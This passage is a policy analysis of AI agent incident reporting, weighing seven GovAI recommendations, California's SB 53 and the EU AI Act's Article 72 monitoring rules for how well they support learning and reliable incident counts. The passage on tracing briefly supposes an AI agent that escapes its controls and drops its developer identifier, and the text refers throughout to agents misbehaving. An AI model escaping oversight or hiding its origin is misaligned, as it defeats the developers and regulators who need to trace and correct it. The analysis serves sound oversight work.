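GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026. The table gives separate assessments of whether each would help engineers learn from single incidents and whether it would make the numbers more reliable.

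| Recommendation | Learning from single incidents | Reliability of the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Make companies report near misses | Large benefit | Could make totals worse unless regulators count near misses separately |
| Include training, testing and internal use | Large benefit | Closes a gap, but needs figures on test runs |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | Large benefit | Small benefit, if investigators uncover earlier incidents |
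| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Moderate benefit | Large benefit, because fewer incidents would go unattributed |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Large benefit | Large benefit if inspectors later sample the data |
| Test safe harbours | Probably more candid reports | More reports, but a break in the series |
| Require plans to fix failures, follow-up and shared lessons | Large benefit | Little effect |

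Most of the brief's seven proposals would mainly improve learning, which is its stated purpose. They address real weaknesses in EU law, which does not require outside investigations or make developers routinely share what they learned. But none would require usage figures, zero returns or random inspections. If governments adopted all seven, engineers would understand individual failures much better, while the public still could not tell whether agents were misbehaving more often per run.

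Better tracing and data retention are the exceptions. If every agent carried an identifier traceable to its developer, a victim such as Hugging Face could report the right company without waiting for the company to come forward. An agent that escaped its controls might not carry the identifier, so developers would still need to keep their own logs.

The Carnegie report supports SB 53's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. It argues that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also treats how to sort incident reports as one of the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risks for years.

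Americans for Responsible Innovation and Ziosi disagree less than they seem to. The first criticises the law as written for lacking verification, while Ziosi's Carnegie report is about how California should build that verification. But checking that a company follows its own safety plan would not measure how many incidents it failed to report, because a company could follow a poor plan perfectly and still miss most of its failures. California would get better incident counts if its inspectors also sampled logs at random.

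The EU could collect better data without passing another law. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on performance "actively and systematically" throughout a system's life. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these monitoring plans. If the template included the amount of use, the number of decisions reviewed at random and the failures found, authorities could begin to calculate harm rates when the first high-risk rules apply three months later. The July 2026 amendment made this less certain by replacing a planned binding act on the template with guidance.
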